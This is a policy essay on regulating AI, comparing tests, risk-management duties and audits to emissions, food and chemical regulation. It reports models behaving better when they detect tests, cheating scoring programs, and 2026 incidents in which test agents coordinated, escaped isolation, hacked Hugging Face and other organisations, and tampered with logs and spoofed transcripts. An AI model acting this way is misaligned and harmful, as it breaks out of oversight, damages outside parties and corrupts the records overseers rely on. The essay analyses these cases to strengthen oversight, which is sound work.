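In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that advanced models sometimes recognise a test and misbehave less when they do, somewhat as Volkswagen's cars did. The researchers trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour fell sharply, but the models also became more likely to recognise tests, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. The tests were artificial, and the results do not show how often released models behave differently for ordinary users.

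Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. A ban that requires proof of a device or an intention to deceive would therefore not cover such a model. The law could instead hold developers responsible for differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. For example, it could treat it as a breach if the model fails in ordinary use at more than twice the rate the developer reported.

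Cheating by the model can also make a test result hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

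If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 100 hours, this model would be far below the threshold under one scoring method and at nearly three times the threshold under the other. There is a case for each method. A buyer who wants to know whether the model can do the work should count tricking the scoring program as a failure, because the task was not done. But a regulator looking for dangerous abilities has less reason to be reassured by a low score, because the model might have been able to complete the task without cheating, and finding a way around the scorer can itself take skill.

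Cheating by a model should count against its developer. A cheating attempt should count as a failure in a test of whether the model is good enough. If the test is of whether the model is too capable to release without safeguards, the attempt should count as a success unless the developer can show that the model could not have done the task honestly. The test rules must settle this in advance, because once the results are in, everyone will know which side each scoring method favours.

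### Who tests, and where

Vehicle regulation divides testing between manufacturers and government agencies. According to He and Jin, US manufacturers must run large-scale tests on vehicles already in use and report defects, while the agencies supervise and test selected vehicles in their own laboratories. The agencies' main leverage is the certificate a manufacturer needs before it can sell a vehicle. A similar division would suit AI. Since the developer has the computers and staff, it could run the large routine test, and the regulator could repeat a small part of it without saying which part.

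The regulator needs its own experts for this. A former California official told He and Jin that new staff take four to five years to master vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems. An AI test may go out of date far sooner than that.

After the truck-engine scandal, regulators changed where and how they measured emissions. The settlement required additional tests to detect new defeat devices, and the EPA introduced portable equipment and a "not-to-exceed" standard. This standard caps emissions across a range of driving conditions, so low emissions in one condition cannot offset high emissions in another. A law on AI could similarly set a limit for each serious risk rather than a single limit on their average.

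The EPA also has broad discretion over how it investigates. The rule banning defeat devices in heavy-duty vehicles lets the agency test an engine in any conditions reasonably expected in normal use (eCFR, *Prohibition of defeat devices*, current as of July 2026). After the Volkswagen case, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its routine checks. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* concludes that clear guidance is not enough without rigorous testing outside the approval process.

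For AI, this means unannounced tests. Officials could open ordinary customer accounts and send requests that look like real ones. A developer that cannot identify these accounts cannot give them special treatment. The model may still detect a test from its content, particularly if the request describes an unlikely emergency or a secret that is suspiciously easy to obtain. Basing the requests on real conversations reduces this risk, but officials must first obtain those conversations and remove personal details.

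Field monitoring uses actual conversations instead of staged requests. The developer draws a random sample, and trained reviewers count the failures. For rare subjects, the developer first needs software to find the relevant conversations, and the count will omit any that the software misses. Privacy is a serious objection when the subject is self-harm, and monitoring finds a problem only after a user has encountered it. It is most useful as a check on the other tests. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 trials in the laboratory and once in 500 in the field, the regulator knows that something is wrong with the laboratory test, even if it does not yet know what.

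A cheaper option than either is a safety margin, which means requiring a better test result than the true rate the regulator wants. The regulator could demand 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000 when it wants a true rate of 90%, or one failure in 20,000 when it would tolerate one in 10,000. Margins protect well against bad luck and small measurement errors, but a margin large enough to cover evasion would cause nearly every honest developer to fail. Volkswagen's cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, and METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 24 times its lowest.

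Measurement error can also favour the firm. The EPA had to set accuracy margins for portable emissions equipment, which raises the question of who should get the benefit of the doubt. It is reasonable to excuse a result that barely exceeds the limit for an ordinary product fault, but where the harm is irreversible, the developer should have to stay below the limit by at least the margin of error.

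For the chatbot, a clause could combine several of these ideas (the wording is invented):

> A public chatbot must not give usable self-harm instructions in reply to more than 1 in 10,000 requests for them in ordinary use. Every three months, the regulator will send the chatbot 30,000 such requests, based on a random sample of real conversations, through ordinary accounts and without notice. Seven or more failures are a breach. After one to six failures, the developer must explain each one within 30 days and correct its cause. A developer must not identify the regulator's accounts or treat them differently.

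Under the clause, a developer with one to six failures gets the benefit of the doubt but must investigate them, which adds a small process-based duty. The clause is realistic only because a tester can ask for self-harm instructions thousands of times and recognise a bad answer. Testing the same way for distress that shows only over weeks of conversation would be far too expensive.

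## Requiring a risk-management process

When a result is too expensive to test for, as with distress that builds up over weeks of chatbot conversation, a drafter can use a process-based obligation instead. The drafter must then decide which steps to require, whether the developer must follow its own plan, and how freely the developer may change the plan later.

### What the duty orders a firm to do

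Process-based rules for food and chemicals share seven main steps. The industrial examples below come from rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied. Some of the AI examples follow Coglianese and Crum, and the rest are illustrations.

| Step | In a food or chemical plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Analyse each chemical process separately and rank it by past incidents and the number of workers it could hurt | List the model's current uses and how it could fail or do harm in each |
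| Set internal limits | Set a limit for every point at which the plant can control a hazard | Decide which test result will trigger extra safeguards |
| Choose controls | Consider alarms, training, safety equipment and other measures | Choose among filters, restricted access and further training of the model |
| Monitor | Check each limit at stated intervals | Keep testing the model and let users report harm |
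| Correct | Remove the cause of a failure, prevent a repeat and keep affected food off the market | Find out why a safeguard failed and restrict the model until it works |
| Record | Keep the hazard analysis and test results on site for inspectors | Keep records of training data, tests and decisions |
| Update | Revise procedures when equipment changes and certify them every year | Revise the plan when the model or its uses change |

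A firm that leaves a hazard out of its hazard analysis sets no limit and chooses no control for it. Such omissions are common. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42.

Coglianese and Crum want AI regulators to ask what a developer trains its system to maximise. A chatbot company may want to protect users in distress and still train its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible. A hazard analysis that covered only the company's intentions would miss that conflict.

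The law should require a developer to make a dated record of its internal limits before testing starts. A developer that picks a limit after seeing the test results can always pick one that its model passes.

### One hazard, from test to release

OpenAI's handling of one model in 2026 shows how these steps can work in practice. The hazard was that the model might help people attack computer systems, or attack them itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of ability for this hazard. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and must also have them during development if the model is at the Critical level. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

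On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

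Reaching the highest level therefore changed the terms of the release without preventing it. An inspector could use records to check much of this, including whether OpenAI set the levels before testing, whether the pause covered all the work it should have, and whether the restrictions were in place on 3 September.

It is harder to judge whether the restrictions were sufficient. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. The result shows how much depends on the safeguards, though not how the released product behaves. Under a pure process-based duty, the developer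 judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

### When a firm prefers not to look

A developer may also avoid finding out about a hazard that would be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer explain why with a model of a firm that makes two decisions.

The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost of C. Planning reveals M, the firm's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan would cost more than it earns. The firm then decides whether to carry it out. The regulator can influence these decisions through two expected penalties: P1 for not planning, and P2 for planning but not carrying out the plan. An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In simplified form:

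> The firm plans if E(M) − C > −P1.
>
> Having planned, it carries out the plan if M > −P2.

E(M) is the gain the firm expects before it plans, including the cost of anything the regulator would force it to do.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to the firm, and otherwise it will reveal nothing useful. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that.

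Now suppose the law requires firms to act on what they find, and planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million. E(M) becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000. The firm would rather not plan, even if planning were free. Without planning, the firm loses the chance of a $1 million gain, and the public loses whatever the planning would have revealed.

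A penalty for not planning can make planning the better choice for the firm. If planning costs $50,000, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so the expected penalty, P1, must be higher than $150,000. If the regulator catches one in five firms that fail to plan, the fine must exceed $750,000. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be enough.

That calculation assumes the regulator can make the firm spend the $2 million. Suppose the only sanction for ignoring the plan is another $1 million fine, again with a one in five chance of detection. Ignoring the expensive measure would then cost the firm $200,000 on average, while adopting it would cost $2 million. Planning is now worth $30,000 to the firm on average, so the firm would plan, but it would ignore the expensive measure if it found one. It would adopt the measure only if the fine were above $10 million. A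 penalty the size of California's would therefore produce a plan without the most expensive safeguard, unless bad publicity, lawsuits or multiple violations added to the cost.

The sums could be much larger for a frontier developer. If a safety study had a 10% chance of delaying a product at a cost of $500 million, the expected cost of running the study would be $50 million. At the same detection rate, the fine for skipping it would have to exceed $250 million.

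A regulator will nearly always notice a missing plan, but it may never notice that a plan omits one hazard. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot and that would be expensive to fix. The expertise that lets a firm find hidden hazards also helps it conceal them. If the regulator cannot judge the quality of the analysis, higher fines strengthen the firm's incentive to leave such hazards out.

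### Planning, carrying out the plan, or both

The same model suggests what a law needs to enforce. It depends on what the firm would do without any penalty.

| Would the firm plan? | Would it carry out the plan? | What the law must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Companies that joined the EU's voluntary environmental management scheme to reduce waste |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts firms that could save money by using fewer toxic chemicals |
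| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with the planning open to inspection | A factory that looks for savings and finds a way to cut pollution at a loss |
| No | No | Both | Food plants, because illness is hard to trace to a particular plant |

The Massachusetts law of 1989 requires only planning, partly for political reasons. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. An activist group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. To avoid a ban or phase-out, industry negotiated the planning law with the group, and the legislature passed it unanimously. The state's guidance says the planning is meant to help firms find reductions that make economic sense for them.

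That approach suits AI hazards that also cost the developer money, such as errors that drive customers away, but not hazards that harm strangers and are fixed by delaying a profitable release. Coglianese and Lazer think firms usually lack enough reason either to plan or to carry out the plan.

A regulator may need to treat the same developer differently for different hazards. The developer already has good reason to study the risk that its costly model weights will be stolen, but it may still choose cheaper security than the public would want because it would not bear all the harm a thief could do. The regulator should therefore concentrate on whether the developer carries out its plan for preventing theft, while for biological weapons the regulator must also examine whether the developer looked hard enough for the risks.

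### How specific should the steps be?

Massachusetts asks firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies and to make a good-faith, reasonable effort to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The EPA's rule on chemical accidents is far more specific. A firm's operating procedures must cover eight subjects, including normal operation, emergency shutdown and what happens when someone departs from the procedure. The firm must also give refresher training at least every three years.

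If the required steps are vague, they are hard to enforce, and an inspector who has grown too close to the firm can interpret every ambiguity in its favour. Very detailed steps prevent this but take away the firm's flexibility.

A drafter can reduce the conflict by specifying which questions a developer must answer without prescribing the answers. For example, a rule could require a developer to state, before each release, who might misuse the model, which tests it ran, which results would have stopped the release and who made the decision. An inspector could easily see whether an answer was missing, and the developer could still change its tests as models change.

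Regulators can also put the detail in guidance. The FDA publishes a guide for fish processors that describes safety plans it would probably accept. Processors may use other measures if they show scientifically that these work. This gives small firms a plan to follow without preventing other firms from using unusual methods. Coglianese and Lazer warn, however, that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding, because following it is the safest way to pass an inspection.

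The steps can be stricter for some developers than for others. Coglianese and Crum would demand more where a model has a wider range of uses or a bad record. If a company's earlier models had leaked sensitive information from their training data, for example, a regulator might require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or official approval of the plan. This is fairer than holding every firm to the rules that the worst one needs, but the law should list the events that trigger the stricter rules, so that developers know what to expect and have less reason to suspect favouritism.

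### Showing the plan to the regulator

A regulator can approve plans before firms use them, keep them on file without approving them, or look at them only during an inspection or after an accident. Early involvement lets the regulator advise firms. Officials who have seen many firms' plans may know of a good solution that one firm has missed, and sharing it takes less effort than having every firm discover it separately. The regulator may learn more from a frontier developer than it can teach, at least until it has built up its own expertise.

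Regulators still need to inspect firms after approving their plans, because a firm can win approval for a good plan and then neglect it. Filing is a reasonable compromise for frontier AI. The developer would submit its plan and test results some weeks before release, and the regulator would have the power to object but no duty to approve. This would let officials concentrate on the few releases that worry them. The law should make clear to developers and the public that the regulator's silence does not mean approval.

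### A plan the firm can rewrite

A firm may later want to change its plan, whoever reviews it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

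Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful rivals would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. This argument is serious, because a pause by one company removes only the risk from that company's next model. Yet any developer can say the same about its rivals, and Anthropic dropped the pledge before having to bear the full consequences of keeping it. If competition makes such a promise too hard for one company to keep, that is a reason for a law to impose it on all of them.

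The pledge was voluntary, but firms can weaken legally required plans in the same way if the law lets them, as California's does so long as the developer publishes the change and a justification. Banning changes would be worse, because an AI developer's plan soon becomes outdated. A better rule would make it easy to strengthen a plan and slower to weaken one. For example (the wording is invented):

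> A developer may add to or strengthen its safety commitments at any time. A change that removes or weakens a commitment takes effect 90 days after the developer sends the regulator its reasons, unless the regulator objects. The old commitment continues to apply to any model that triggered it before the developer sent its reasons.

The last sentence prevents a developer from testing a model, disliking the result and then raising the limit. The clause has two weaknesses. First, it is not always obvious whether a change weakens the plan, and somebody must decide. Anthropic's revision, for example, removed a pledge to pause but gave risk reports a larger role, and people could disagree about the overall effect. Second, the clause makes promises riskier for developers, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise less. The law would therefore have to set some minimum commitments.

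### Toxic chemicals

Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that an earlier presentation of this research put the difference from similar plants at nearly 60,000 pounds. That would be most of the pollution from a plant that released 100,000 pounds, but less than 1% from one that released 10 million.

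The comparison filters out national trends, such as a recession that hit every state, but it cannot fully separate the effects of the laws from the effects of whatever led those 14 states to pass them. For example, Massachusetts firms had just escaped a likely ban and might have reduced their use of toxic chemicals even without the law, to prevent another attempt.

The data also came from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that reported releases could rise or fall depending on how well regulators can verify them. A plant that starts measuring carefully may report more pollution without causing more. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if a new law led developers to search harder for incidents and so report more of them.

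In Massachusetts, about 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning, although the law did not require them to. This supports the idea that some firms will make improvements once they have identified them. But a firm could say this after completing one cheap project out of ten, and the survey does not show what firms would have done without the law. The state also claimed that its law was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. Toxic emissions fell by 87%, but several other New England states without comparable laws also beat the national average.

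### Food safety

The best evidence on food concerns the FDA's rule for fruit juice, which uses the same hazard-analysis routine as the rule for meat. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) analysed national data on food poisoning from 1998 to 2008 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a group that it does not. It found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year.

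The method removes the effect of changes common to both groups, such as better reporting of food poisoning in general, but not of other changes that affect only juice. One of these was a requirement for warning labels on untreated juice, which the FDA made final in July 1998, according to Buzby and Crutchfield. Large processors did not have to comply with the planning rule until January 2002, and small ones until a year later, according to Food Safety Magazine, so the labels could have affected what people bought for several years before then.

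The study also cannot separate the effect of planning from that of the performance standard introduced with it. Food Safety Magazine reports that the FDA's advisers had recommended both safety plans and a "5-log reduction", which means treating juice so that no more than one germ in 100,000 survives. A critic argued in the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* that pasteurisation, not the plans, solved the problem. If so, the FDA could have achieved much the same result by requiring the standard alone. The plans may still have helped processors maintain the treatment every day, but the national illness figures cannot show whether they did.

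Minor and Parrett concluded that the benefits compared favourably with the estimated cost. According to the Mercatus Center, the FDA estimated the recurring cost at $23 million a year. That is roughly $45,000 to $50,000 per illness prevented, so the conclusion depends heavily on how many of those illnesses were severe and on the value placed on avoiding them.

The evidence on meat is weaker. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after plants had to adopt safety plans. National surveillance also recorded a 23% fall in illnesses from seven major bacteria between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so other changes in farming, shops or kitchens could explain part of the fall. So could the bacterial performance standards that the Department of Agriculture introduced alongside the plans.

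Compliance was poor as well. Besides the violations at 44 of the 47 meat and poultry plants, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules three years after the FDA began requiring them. FDA inspectors visited about once a year and usually examined one product line. In about half of these visits, that line was not running, so they could check only the paperwork. Even flawed plans may have made food safer, or most violations may have been minor. But if food became safer while so many plans were defective, the plans may explain less of the improvement.

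### The firm's motives

Evidence from environmental programmes run by companies and agencies helps explain why results vary. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted formal environmental management because their customers insisted on it. Managers at these factories reported better results for energy use, recycling, spills and leaks than managers at factories without such systems, but no significant difference in other areas. The managers were judging their own factories, so some of the reported improvement may have been wishful thinking.

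About 300 firms joined a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers that began in 1998. They could show large improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme began, so it was less impressive than it looked. Legislators should expect similar claims about AI laws. If a developer already had a good safety framework when a law took effect, that framework does not prove that the law worked.

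Some people at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise suspected that managers' commitment matters more than the management system. A committed company may adopt a formal system and also perform well, without the system causing the performance. A law that requires a company to write a plan cannot make the chief executive care about it. This limits what process-based duties can achieve, but the objection is weaker than it may seem because enforcement can also change priorities. Some companies now regarded as environmental leaders took the subject seriously only after regulators prosecuted them or took other major action against them.

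Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies could improve environmental performance, but not significantly or reliably enough to be the main approach to protecting the environment. In 2025, Coglianese and Crum cited the toxics and juice studies as evidence of reduced risk and recommended management-based regulation as the main approach to AI. These positions are compatible, because regulators can usually measure pollution but often cannot measure the harm from AI. But the recommendation for AI depends more on the weakness of the alternatives than on proof that planning works well.

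### Chemical accidents

Chemical accidents resemble the worst AI risks more closely, because the greatest concern in both cases is a rare disaster. In 1984, an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people and led the United States to require hazard analysis and accident planning. Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997.

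It is hard to credit the federal rules with that fall, because the workplace rule came in 1992, halfway through the decade, and the EPA's rule only in 1996. The industry's main trade association had also started requiring its members to plan against accidents around the time Congress acted in 1990.

In a larger study described by Coglianese and Nash, Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. He found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from local communities all affected accident and injury rates. That makes it risky to attribute a change in accidents to planning alone.

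One participant in the conference guessed that companies spent close to 100,000 hours of management time a year on paperwork for the EPA's rule, which is less than seven hours per facility across 15,000 facilities. If the guess is right, either the planning takes very little time or many firms do not do much of it.

With enough data, researchers could find out whether planning reduces leaks and injuries, because these happen often enough to measure. Disasters on the scale of Bhopal are so rare that a country could go decades without one whether or not its plans were any good. An AI regulator can likewise use reports of small incidents to learn whether developers' plans work, but only for hazards where small failures have the same causes as large ones.

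## Auditing a risk-management process

Disasters are too rare to show whether a developer's risk-management process works, so an auditor has to examine the process itself and how staff carry it out. The auditor can ask whether the process exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it is good enough, with each question taking more work to answer than the one before.

Suppose a developer tests how well its AI agents can hack. Under its plan, the developer will run these tests only on computers cut off from the internet, and an engineer will review every security alarm within a day.

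| Question | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the process exist? | The plan, its earlier versions and the names of the people responsible | Staff wrote the plan after the tests it covers |
| Do staff follow it? | Logs, test records and interviews | Alarms with no recorded response |
| Is it good enough? | Repeat tests, access to the model, and the developer's argument that its safeguards suffice | The auditor's own agent gets out |

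An auditor can read a risk-management plan in an afternoon, but checking whether staff follow it takes longer. The auditor might pick 50 alarms at random and ask what the engineer did about each. If staff ignored one alarm in ten, the sample would almost certainly include an ignored alarm, but if they ignored one in a hundred, it would include none about 60% of the time, and even one ignored alarm could be important. Interviews can reveal some of what the sample misses, because an engineer may mention that a colleague switched off a noisy monitor, which no log would record.

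An auditor can answer the first two questions mainly with what Buscemi and colleagues call controls, but the third also requires tests. Their paper describes the two as complementary because controls establish who was accountable and tests provide evidence of performance.

### New York City's bias audits

Regulators can struggle even to establish that a required process exists. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. These conditions don't limit how biased the tool may be, so an inspector mostly has to check for an audit and the notices.

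The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which was weak evidence of compliance because applicants may not know that software rejected them, and operators correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

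Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law also leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other factors. An employer that regards its software as a minor factor will not commission an audit, so a missing audit does not prove a breach. A drafter could require employers that consider themselves exempt to keep a dated explanation of why, which would at least give an inspector something to check.

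A compute threshold makes it easier to establish whether a regulation covers a frontier developer. But the developer still has to decide whether a particular model triggers the safeguards in its own framework.

### A disputed breach in California

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had departed from its own safety framework and so broken California's SB 53. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said the framework required extra safeguards to prevent a model at this level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

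OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, although it said it had no definitive way to measure it.

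The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to be public as of early October 2026.

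Because the sentence is unclear, an auditor's task would depend on whose reading of it was right. Under the Midas Project's reading, the auditor would only need to check records to see whether the safeguards were in place, but under OpenAI's, the auditor would have to judge whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy, a technical question that could be disputed.

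OpenAI could have prevented much of this argument by clarifying the framework before the release, as SB 53 allowed. A law could require that if a commitment has two reasonable readings, the stricter one applies until the developer publishes a clarification. This would encourage developers to write clearly, but it might also lead them to commit to less.

### The safety case

To judge whether a process is good enough, an auditor needs to know why the developer thinks it is. A developer can explain this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

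For the hacking tests, the main claim might be that no agent will attack a computer outside the test. The developer could support it with three smaller claims: the test computers have no route to the internet, monitoring would detect an escape, and staff would stop an escaped agent before it did harm. The evidence for these claims might be a failed break-out attempt by expert attackers, a trial in which the monitoring caught staged escapes, and a timed emergency drill.

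The reviewer's job is to look for ways the main claim could be false even if all the evidence is genuine. The expert attackers may have tested an older network, or the drill may have taken place on a weekday afternoon when everybody was at work. The case may also omit a hazard. If it considers only one agent at a time, it does not rule out an escape by several agents working together.

A reviewer should also ask whether one event could defeat several safeguards. Suppose isolation fails in one test in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 20. If the failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in one test in 2,000, and a developer that ran 500 tests a year would have about a 22% chance of at least one unnoticed escape. But if any agent able to escape could also disable the monitoring, the rate would be one test in 100, or about five unnoticed escapes a year. The developer's conclusion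 could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 even if its figure for each safeguard were correct.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer selects the evidence. A long document full of favourable tests can persuade a reviewer who has no means of running others. The law should therefore give reviewers access to the model and its safeguards, and enough time and money to try to disprove the main claim. Reviewers can also ask the developer which result would have made it abandon the claim. If it cannot name one, its tests were probably not a serious attempt to find problems.

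A reviewer can reject a safety case without knowing exactly how much risk is acceptable, because a claim based on an outdated test is unsupported whatever the limit is. But somebody must decide whether a 22% chance of an unnoticed escape is tolerable before the reviewer can accept the case, and an audit cannot settle that question if the law does not specify who decides.

### When agents escaped from their tests

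In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a real test of this kind during cybersecurity testing of several models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models, operating under reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was the main cause of the incident.

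OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days on a shared message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents apparently wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

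OpenAI had procedures that should have prevented this or stopped it early:

| Procedure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolating the agents | They got past the controls and reached the internet |
| Filtering dangerous cyber activity | OpenAI did this in its public products but not in these tests |
| Monitoring | OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others |
| Responding to incidents | Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |

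OpenAI concluded that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the Hugging Face breach, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents were already exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. OpenAI's technical report also found that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. An auditor would therefore have needed to ask where OpenAI used these guardrails, because it could truthfully have said that it had them.

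Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general alleged that OpenAI was unaware of it until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a presentation by OpenAI. In that account, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have some credentials revoked, and discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it learned that they had already been revoked. This account is slightly more favorable to OpenAI, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

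The attorneys general also cited press reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many simultaneous evaluations. If these allegations are accurate, an auditor would have been more likely to learn of the problems by interviewing engineers than by reading the safety framework.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The word "misconfigured" suggests that staff had set up the tests wrongly, and an auditor might have found the error by comparing the settings with the company's own instructions.

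### Paperwork or evidence?

Critics say process-based duties produce paperwork instead of safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as little more than an instruction to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The July incident seems to support the critics, because OpenAI had a safety framework, isolation controls and monitoring, but its agents still attacked another company.

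Defenders can answer that records made the failure traceable. Because OpenAI had kept transcripts and messages, investigators could establish how many agents took part, what they were trying to do and when the behaviour began. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a summary of the investigation that the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. Without records, OpenAI could not have dated the first signs to May, and outsiders could not have held that against it. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about earlier intrusions and staff concerns over safeguards.

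This defence is right that the records help explain the failure, but they did not prevent it. There had been signs of trouble for weeks, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests acted on them in time. OpenAI may also have kept the records for its own engineering purposes, in which case they are not evidence that a legal duty to keep them would work.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. According to Greenblatt, they tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An auditor who trusted such transcripts could conclude that an agent had followed the rules when it had not. A log that reveals later changes would not solve this, because an agent could write an entry that was false from the start. Developers should store logs where the agents under test cannot write to them, and auditors should compare them with separate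 records, such as network records.

The critics are therefore right about a duty that a company can meet just by producing a document. A duty to investigate each alarm by a deadline, and to name a person who must stop the test if nobody can explain the alarm, would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI more directly. An auditor could check compliance by reading dated records and staging an alarm.

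### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

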